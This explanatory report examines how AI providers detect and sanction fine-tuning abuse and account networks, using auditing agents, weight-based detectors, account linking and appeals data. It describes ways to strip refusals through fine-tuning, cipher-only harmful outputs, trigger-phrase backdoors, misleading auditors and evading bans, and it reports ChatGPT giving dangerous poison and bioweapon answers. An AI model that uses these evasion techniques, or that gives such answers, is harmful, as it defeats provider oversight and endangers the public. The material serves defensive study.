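Google's monitoring rules do not mention tuned models, but the rules for most of its own models cover its generative AI services as a whole, so they probably apply to tuned models too. Anthropic's fine-tuning clause does not mention monitoring, and its Covered Models clause applies only to the models it lists. Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon opened to fine-tuning in 2024, is not one of them. It is also not among the Bedrock models whose traffic AWS stores for abuse detection.

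The strictest retention rules therefore depend on how capable the original model is, not on the risk that a customer has removed its refusals. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where a stronger model can do more damage. But a company may monitor a weaker model less closely even after a customer has tuned it to answer almost anything.

### An AI agent that audits tuning jobs

Monitoring daily use can catch abuse only after the customer has the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an earlier check. An AI agent receives the training data and the original and tuned models, then scores the job's risk from 0 to 10 before the customer can use the tuned model.

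The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could use several tools in any order. It could read individual training examples or ask for a summary of the whole file. It could ask both models the same question and compare their answers, or run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to a suspected attack and write short programs to encode or decode text.

These tools matter because some tuned models look safe under ordinary tests. One model in the study had learned to give harmful answers only in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples, asked a harmful question in it and decoded the answer. The original model gave a confused reply to the same question.

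Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight malicious and five harmless models, all trained through OpenAI's service. The malicious models included two that used ciphers, one that misbehaved only after a trigger phrase, and one whose training file was 99% ordinary data. The harmless models included one trained on protein data and another on Kashmiri, a language with little training text.

OpenAI's moderation software found nothing in most of the malicious datasets. In the file with 1% malicious data, it flagged only innocent examples, such as a passage about why people fear death. The auditing agent did much better, but its success depended heavily on its tools.

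| Tools | Malicious jobs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All the tools for reading, testing and coding | 56.2% |

The agent's 1% false-positive rate reflects a single false alarm. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so the headline result comes from 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. When they moved the threshold to exclude that false alarm, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. The false-positive rate for real customers could easily be 0.3% or 3%, and their datasets are far more varied than the five harmless ones tested.

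Some false alarms were understandable. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. The agent also gave the protein model high risk scores because it wrongly classified the training data as containing false medical information. It might make the same mistake with Fernside's drug doses for cats.

A simple version of the audit, in which the agent only read the training data and questioned both models, took a few minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the tuning jobs in the study. Egler and colleagues also had another agent review ten such audits and investigate further. With no false alarms, this method detected 49.4% of malicious jobs, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The improvement probably justifies roughly ten times the cost, at least for jobs that already look suspicious.

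Stronger auditors will probably help. With the simple set of tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate, and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. But attackers can adapt by using codes the auditor can't read or by planting text meant to mislead it. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, though they expected a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

A provider can also examine the tuned model's weights, which it already holds. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared models before and after tuning and, across four model designs, perfectly separated clean models from those with 1% contaminated training data. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looked for signs of harmful training in the changed weights. When 5% of the training was harmful, its method ranked a harmful model above a harmless one 99.5% of the time, on average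 across four base models.

The second method did slightly better, at 99.8%, when the comparison model had trained on the same harmful questions but with refusals as answers. This suggests that the method detects what the model learned to do and not just the subject of its training data, which is encouraging for a security company with alarming but legitimate data. Both papers tested models that the researchers had trained themselves, so a provider would still need to know how many false alarms the methods raise among thousands of real customers.

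### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that customers order 10,000 tuning jobs and 10 are malicious. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Even if it caught all 10 malicious jobs, only about 9% of its roughly 110 alarms would be correct.

The auditing agent would do worse, because it catches 56.2% of malicious jobs. It would flag five or six of them and still raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 5% of flagged customers would be abusers, so a provider that automatically closed every flagged account would remove about 18 honest customers for each abuser.

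The detector is still useful because it cuts 10,000 jobs to about 106 while keeping more than half of the malicious ones. At the average rate of nearly 900 tuned models a day in OpenAI's first months with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10,000 jobs would take about eleven days to accumulate. That works out to about ten flagged jobs a day, which a small team could easily investigate. The calculation supports using the audit to decide which jobs people should review, and it is a strong argument against suspending customers based on the audit alone.

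The share of flags that are correct depends on how common abuse is. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, the same audit would correctly flag 56 and wrongly flag 99, so more than a third of its flags would be correct. Abuse may be more common among new accounts than established ones, and if so, the same score should carry more weight for a new account.

### Adding evidence from the account's history

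A provider can improve these odds with a second signal. Suppose it also checks for a suspicious payment history, which, again using invented rates, half of malicious customers and 2% of honest customers have. If the payment signal is independent of the audit, it will appear in about three of the malicious jobs that the audit flagged and in two of the 100 harmless ones. About 58% of the jobs with both signals would then be malicious, up from 5%.

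The calculation works by multiplying odds:

odds after a signal = odds before × (rate among malicious jobs ÷ rate among harmless jobs)

The odds that the job is malicious start at 1 to 999. The audit flags 56.2% of malicious jobs and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 56.2, to about 1 to 18. The payment history multiplies them by another 25, to about 1.4 to 1.

However, if the provider required both signals, it would find about three of the ten malicious jobs instead of five or six. It would do better to investigate the jobs with both signals first and then the others.

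This second multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent both among malicious customers and among honest ones, which they often would not be. For example, if the provider used earlier content warnings instead of payment history as its second signal, an honest security firm might have received warnings because it asks about malware, and its tuning data might alarm the auditor for the same reason.

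Suppose earlier warnings are as rare as bad payment histories among honest customers in general, but 20% of the honest customers whom the audit flags have them. About three malicious jobs and 20 harmless ones would then show both signals, so only 12% of those jobs would be malicious. A provider that assumed the signals were independent would put the figure at 58% and be far too confident that it had found abusers.

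Repeating the same audit has a similar weakness. It can correct random errors, which may be why the team of agents did better, but it won't help if every auditor mistakes veterinary doses for dangerous advice. Payment records and login locations are more useful because they come from outside the training file, and links to other suspicious accounts can also help.

A clean history can also mislead the provider. If a thief uses Fernside's key to start a tuning job, years of harmless use and regular payments would make the job look safer than it is. A sudden change, such as a job from an unfamiliar location or a training file with no veterinary emails, is then better evidence than the overall record.

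## Warnings, rejected jobs, bans and appeals

A provider that suspects abuse can take steps ranging from rejecting a training file to calling the police. Companies regularly announce bans on scammers and propagandists, and developers complain publicly about rejected files. But it is hard to find even one ban that a provider has publicly attributed to harmful fine-tuning.

### From a failed job to the police

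The mildest sanctions, a failed job and a blocked model, affect only the tuning work. The customer keeps the account and can try again, as Microsoft suggests in its error message.

A warning applies to the whole account. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists grounds including harmful content, attempts to get around safety filters, phishing, misuse of API keys and abnormal use. The customer loses nothing at this stage, but further violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach a threshold. One abusive clinic could therefore lead to a warning for all of Fernside.

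Google notifies customers after it confirms a violation. If they keep breaking the rules, it may restrict their access to its AI products, their Google account or both. For a small business that keeps its email and documents with Google, restrictions on the account could be worse than losing access to the model.

Some restrictions are narrower. OpenAI can delay a user's answer for extra checks and stops the request if the checks fail. Anthropic can put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account stays in good standing.

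OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides on a ban. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context and consider any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The document is mainly about violence on ChatGPT, so OpenAI may handle API abuse differently.

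OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Harmful fine-tuning alone would rarely meet that standard, because a training file can be full of dangerous answers without revealing a victim or a plan.

| Sanction | What it affects | Companies that have described or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed job | One training run | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Blocked model | One tuned model | OpenAI, Microsoft |
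| Warning | Nothing yet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft |
| Restriction or suspension | One user, one model or a whole organisation | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Ban | The account, and sometimes the person's other accounts | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Police referral | The person | OpenAI, Microsoft |

It is unclear how the first two sanctions connect to the rest. OpenAI does not list failed tuning jobs among its grounds for a warning, so a customer can't tell whether ten failures in a month would count against the account. Ignoring failures would let someone with a harmful dataset keep resubmitting it until a version passes, but counting every failure could lead to honest customers with awkward data losing their accounts.

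### Bans for ordinary use

Apart from bans for copying models through distillation, the bans that companies publicise mostly concern ordinary chatbot use. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its paid adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff using ChatGPT then pressured the men into sending money. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The gang may never have needed a fine-tuned model, because OpenAI says it instructed the chatbot to play the receptionist, which takes only a written prompt.

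The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, but their later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider operation also ran AI models on its own machines, where OpenAI's bans have no effect.

Later cases look similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts used to write social media posts under invented identities and to request code for automating logins. Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of pro-Russia accounts in August.

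Anthropic said in September that it had blocked users who tried to use its models for potentially harmful work on viruses and toxins, according to Israel National News' *Anthropic blocks AI users over suspected bioweapons research* (2026). Tom's Guide called them researchers in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A biologist with a legitimate project and someone planning an attack may ask some of the same questions, so a ban in this field carries a high risk of error.

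One possible reason fine-tuning is missing from these cases is that abusers rarely bother with it, because ordinary chat or a downloaded model is good enough. Providers may also stop some attempts by failing the job and see nothing worth announcing. They may also miss attempts, since OpenAI's moderation software found nothing in most of the malicious datasets in tests by Egler and colleagues. The first reason is plausible for scams and propaganda, which need fluent text more than forbidden knowledge. For weapons or malware, missed cases are a more serious possibility, and a short list of public bans is poor evidence that there have been none.

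### The bioweapon accounts

In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had banned people who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons. The story came from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July.

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarised the Journal's finding that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

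OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* pointed out that the law did not require OpenAI to do so. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such questions to the police when it judges the danger credible.

The claim became slightly broader as more outlets reported it. The Decoder reported that some of the users got step-by-step guides, while CybersecAsia implied that all of them got workable instructions. The outlets also differ on timing, with Pearl placing the questions in summer 2025 and The Decoder placing them in the period since then.

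These people were using ordinary ChatGPT, not fine-tuned models. Some of them got dangerous answers without removing any safeguards, and OpenAI banned them only after they had received those answers.

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI refers more cases than it did before the Journal's investigation.

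Congress may take some of this decision away from companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. It is unclear whether one banned customer would count as an incident.

### Harmless files that fail

Developers have described several fine-tuning jobs that they believe a provider wrongly rejected. Outsiders can't easily check whether the data was as harmless as the developers thought.

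A customer called thomas11, who had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in a year, complained in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had rejected his $500 job for harassment. The data taught a model a small, specialised programming language and, he wrote, did not contain a single negative word. He demanded a refund or a working model. He later reported that OpenAI's support chatbot had told him he was never charged, because the job had failed. By then he had spent a week trying to run jobs that got stuck while OpenAI validated the files.

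thomas11 also mentioned that OpenAI had wrongly flagged his jobs several times before, when they cost only $5 each. He evidently still had his account. This is only one customer's experience, but it suggests that repeated failures do not automatically lead to a ban.

Other developers tried to find the offending examples themselves. OpenAI offers a public moderation tool that scores text for harmful content. The customer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* ran every example through it at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI still refused to tune GPT-4.1 mini and several other models on the file, though it had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another developer wrote a script to separate acceptable examples from suspect ones. Almost everything passed, but the job failed. The developer asked whether OpenAI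 used a stricter screen for tuning, or added up small risks across the whole file.

OpenAI could have a good reason to do either, since a file can be harmful even when every line of it passes. But the developers learned only that the file contained too many examples that broke the rules or that it was an attempt to produce forbidden outputs. An honest customer can't correct a dataset with so little information. More detail would also help dishonest customers, but providers could tell established customers more than they tell new ones.

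Sometimes the provider's own test seems to be at fault. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis. When the new model failed, the customer retrained with an older dataset and the same settings that had previously produced a passing model, and the retrained model failed too. According to a reply on the forum, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

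A test can also fail to produce a result. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that training took about 47 minutes, and then OpenAI's check of the model against its usage policies hit an internal error. The job failed after the last retry. Withholding an untested model is the safe choice, but the customer has done nothing wrong and should get another test without paying for the training again.

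In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Microsoft's training screen had rejected their organisation's data for violence, even though Microsoft had approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models. The organisation was building a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and Ayala wrote that the flagged examples were essential. The approval did not extend to the training data, although both served the same purpose.

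### What a customer can appeal

OpenAI's warning and ban emails contain a link for appeals, and customers who can't find the email can use OpenAI's online form. Customers give their user and organisation IDs and explain how they were using the service. OpenAI also asks them to say when they think someone may have compromised the account and to give details of any charges they don't recognise. This gives the victim of a stolen key a way to show that someone else was responsible.

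Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach its appeal form. If it has put an organisation on hold, a member can request a review from the same screen, and customers can dispute a warning by email. Banned users on Anthropic's consumer plans can still delete their accounts and, depending on the violation, export their data. Google puts an appeal link in its restriction notice.

A rejected tuning job is harder to appeal, because these procedures are for customers who have received a warning or lost access, and a developer with a rejected job has done neither. OpenAI's staff told thomas11 to write to the general support address. This gap could matter more to Fernside than the appeal process for bans, because an honest business is probably much more likely to have a job wrongly rejected than to be wrongly banned.

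### Researchers who break the rules

Safety researchers often need to do what the contract forbids. Repeating the experiment with ten harmful examples, for instance, would very probably breach OpenAI's current rules. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies had a comprehensive exemption for researchers.

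In 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one was a promise not to sue people who tested a company's models in good faith, and the technical one was a promise not to close their accounts for doing so. The technical safe harbour matters more for everyday research because a lawsuit is unlikely, but an automated system can ban an account in the middle of a project, and the researcher may lose access to every model trained for that project.

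Companies offer bug bounties, which pay people who find a fault and report it privately, and researcher-access programmes, which give approved academics credits or special access. Neither is a general exemption from the rules, because the company decides which faults it will pay for and whom it will approve. A researcher who wants to study something the company would prefer not to have studied is still bound by the same rules as any other customer.

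The main objection to a safe harbour is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Both groups would start by uploading harmful examples, training the model and seeing what it will answer. An abuser who wanted the answers could write up a few findings as cover.

A provider could require people to register a project in advance, under their own name and with an institution that will vouch for them, and to report their results within a fixed time. This would add little work for real researchers, and most abusers would avoid leaving such a record. But if the company runs the register, it can turn away its critics, which is why supporters of the 2024 letter wanted independent reviewers to assess applications.

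The protection could also cover a registered researcher's account but not their tuned model. If the model started giving dangerous answers, the provider could disable it immediately and leave the account open while asking questions. This would limit the damage from a false claim, though not from answers the person had already saved.

### What companies publish

Companies used to disclose very little about enforcement. Klyman reports that the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Stanford researchers, scored ten leading developers on how much they disclosed. All ten published what their rules forbade, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

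Anthropic now publishes the most useful figures. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The total for the first half of 2025 was 690,000, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

Very few of these people can have been dangerous. Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve and accounts that violate its general terms, and it doesn't break down the total by cause. The figures therefore don't show how many bans involved the API, let alone fine-tuning.

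In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or just over one for every ten appeals. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Either Anthropic now bans more people by mistake or it has become more willing to reverse bans.

Fewer than 0.4% of all bans in the period were overturned, but this doesn't measure how many were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Some of them may have been innocent people who opened a new account or moved to another company. Someone with ten throwaway accounts also has little reason to appeal. An independent review of a random sample of bans would give a better estimate of the error rate.

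OpenAI publishes less about its bans, and the headline figures in its *Trust & transparency* do not include a count of banned accounts. They do include 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 146 were for content and 28 were emergencies. OpenAI also reports making more than 126,000 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases.

Klyman explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require enforcement, through warnings, limits on functions or loss of service. Anthropic publishes enforcement reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but these cover only certain features of its Claude.ai website.

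OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months. According to Bot Mutiny, the report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised cases and data on how OpenAI detects and responds to threats to public safety. To explain how it handles fine-tuning abuse, OpenAI would also have to publish the number of tuning jobs it rejected, customers who resubmitted them and accounts it closed as a result.

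## Networks of replacement accounts, 2025 to 2026

A banned user can open another account, and an organised group can open thousands before the provider closes the first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described groups that worked this way. Their cases concern ordinary use of standard models, and neither company reports that anyone involved ordered a fine-tuning job. A fine-tuning provider would still have the same difficulty recognising that many accounts belong to one customer.

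### One conversation per account

In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it for a new one. OpenAI called the operation ScopeCreep because the developer had hidden the malware in a fake version of a tool that draws a gun sight on the screen in video games.

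Each account held very little evidence that the developer was building a program to steal passwords, which became clear only when the conversations were read together. In one conversation, the developer wanted help with a web connection that kept failing, an everyday programming problem. In another, the developer asked how to make Windows' antivirus software ignore certain files, which system administrators sometimes need to do.

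OpenAI credits its large-scale detection of cyber abuse but doesn't explain how it linked the accounts. The code probably helped, since the developer kept pasting in parts of the same program along with its error messages. The pasted code and messages also let OpenAI see the servers that controlled infected computers. OpenAI banned all the accounts, and the site hosting the fake tool took it down. The malware does not seem to have spread widely. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts there were or how many improvements the developer got before the bans.

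A few months later, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) described another Russian-speaking operator, who used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. Here too, the continuing project was a better clue than any single request.

Nimmo and colleagues believed that a group connected to a marketing company in the Philippines tried several times to return after OpenAI banned it for mass-producing political comments. An influence operation probably linked to Iran returned after OpenAI disrupted it in August 2024. OpenAI recognised it even though it had become more careful about keeping its projects separate.

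### Three campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic described a much larger operation. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

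| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Evidence Anthropic gave for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly 80% | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

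Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, other than the prompt itself. Anthropic also compared IP addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their services.

The prompts were often unremarkable. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The request became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

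Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because its hundreds of accounts were of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This made the campaign easier to recognise, because thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together.

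Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. That is sensible, but some of the burden falls on students and independent researchers, who may have less paperwork to offer than an established business. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in April, Toner (2026) described the same trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access, and judged that companies have had mixed success against misuse.

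Anthropic also built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts. It began work on making Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for ordinary customers.

### Resellers

The companies got much of their access from resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell the use of them. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Resellers also spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so no single ban could stop them.

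Distillation is only part of this business. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in China whose customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some resellers hire real people to pass identity checks on a stranger's behalf.

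Some resellers also cheat their customers by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *KBF*. They ask the official model obscure factual questions, keep those it answers consistently, even if wrongly, and then put the same questions to the reseller. A different model tends to make different mistakes, so too many mismatches indicate a substitution. In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Seven of the 28 services the researchers tested on six reselling platforms did not match the advertised model.

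An advert for cheap Claude access is therefore weak evidence that the seller has any Claude accounts. An investigator could buy some access and run the test before looking for the accounts behind it. Even for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, a test costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

### Replies from China, and larger campaigns

Published replies from the accused companies are scarce. In July 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, China's Ministry of Commerce answered a question about American threats of investigations and sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises the statement, in which the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The second point is true, and Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate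 method, but the prevalence of distillation doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic had by then also accused Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic sent a letter dated 10 June to senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Uren reports the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

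Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published its story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

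Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
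| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the figure in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have connected more accounts to it. Either way, a provider's first estimate of a network can be far too low.

Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently sharing suppliers.

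According to Anthropic, Moonshot had been forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as if they came from Kimi. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is about what a light user would send. The content of the requests would also have looked normal, because they came from real customers.

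MiniMax and SenseTime used resellers in other ways. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that the service was meant to collect its users' conversations. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which a company can do without having any accounts that Anthropic could ban.

Anthropic used to ban resellers' accounts one by one, but now tries to work out which organisation is behind them and act against the whole network. It can also require a suspicious account to pass an identity check, and it bans accounts that fail.

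All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Its accusations have some outside support. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, names six companies, five of which were also in Anthropic's September report. But the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from Anthropic, and some of their dates are doubtful. For example, they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September 2025.

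### When the customer wants a tuned model

Distillation takes a great many exchanges, and this traffic exposes the network. The agencies therefore advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions used far more than one person would need.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals may need only one successful tuning job with as few as ten examples, the number used in the 2023 experiment. A job that small would not show up in any measure of volume, nor would a few earlier failed attempts if each came from a different account. The customer might then use the tuned model heavily, but someone who wants only a few dangerous answers would not need to.

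Unlike a chatbot provider, a tuning provider also has training files, and it can compare a new one with those it has already rejected. It could do this without an employee reading either file by comparing a short code, or fingerprint, computed from each. An exact fingerprint misses a file that has changed even slightly, so the provider would also need to compare overlapping fragments. It could keep the fingerprints of rejected files after the customer deletes the originals, though it should tell customers that it does so.

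The provider also has more time to investigate fine-tuning abuse than distillation, because a tuning customer gets nothing until the provider releases the model. A distiller benefits from each answer as soon as it arrives, so the harm to the provider grows during an investigation. If a new tuning job resembles one from a banned account, the provider can hold the finished model for a day while somebody investigates. For an honest customer, a day's delay is much less serious than losing the account.

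OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new organisations in May 2026, so an abuser there would need an account that had already been used for fine-tuning, perhaps a stolen one. Services that still accept new customers can still be abused through replacement accounts.

### Sixty accounts

Suppose a group opens 60 accounts and orders one harmful tuning job from each. The provider is good at its work and catches each account 95% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of escape. If the accounts escape or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

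1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The provider will catch about 57 of the 60 accounts on average, but the group will still very probably get its model. If the provider caught 99% of accounts, the group would still have a 45% chance of success. To bring that down to 5%, the provider would have to catch more than 99.9% of accounts, which is unrealistic for a screen that must also let honest customers through.

If the provider can link the accounts, catching one leads it to all the others, so the group succeeds only if every account escapes detection. With 60 accounts, that is practically impossible against the same detector.

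| Chance of catching each account on its own | Chance that at least one account survives, without links | The same chance if one detection removes all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 45% | Almost 0% |

A detector that catches only one account in twenty does far better with perfect account linking than an excellent detector does with no linking. Opening more accounts helps the group if the provider treats them separately, but if the provider links them, each extra account gives it another chance to catch the group.

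In practice, investigations don't find every link between accounts. If an investigation finds nine in ten of the accounts that the detector missed, each account's chance of survival falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one account in the group survives falls from 95% to 26%. This improvement is equivalent to raising the detection rate on individual accounts to 99.5%. But a provider can also find the links within one group of accounts and miss another group entirely, as happened with Alibaba's second pool.

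The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it fits best when they differ enough for each to have its own chance of success. If all 60 accounts submit the same file, a screen that misses it once may miss it every time, and a screen that blocks it once will probably block it every time, so the extra accounts add little.

The provider should also look for links between accounts before it releases a tuned model, since a later ban can't take back answers the group has saved.

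The number of bans is a poor measure of how well a provider stops these networks. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and the 25,000 accounts in its letter about Alibaba would be about 0.2% of that total. A provider could close millions of throwaway accounts and leave a persistent network intact. It would learn more by measuring how many accounts it finds from each initial detection and how often a banned group reappears.

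The main danger is linking an honest customer to a fraudulent network by mistake. Fernside might share an office internet connection with a fraudster, or an accountant might pay the bills of 30 unrelated companies with one card. If 1% of 5,000 linked accounts were linked by mistake, banning them all would cut off about 50 honest customers. A provider should have several kinds of evidence before it bans a whole network, and it could first ask the holders of doubtful accounts for an identity check, as Anthropic does.

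### Sharing indicators between companies

A group that fails at one provider can try another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

Companies already share technical indicators that identify a group, such as internet addresses or patterns of behaviour. OpenAI banned one Chinese influence operation after a lead from Meta, according to Nimmo and colleagues. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). That February,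 Google had disclosed a campaign against its Gemini models in which more than 100,000 prompts targeted their reasoning, according to The Hacker News.

These arrangements could cover fine-tuning too. If OpenAI rejected a file full of harmful examples, it could share the file's fingerprint with other providers without sharing the file itself. This would be most useful against someone who takes the same dataset from one service to the next. None of these companies has described doing this.

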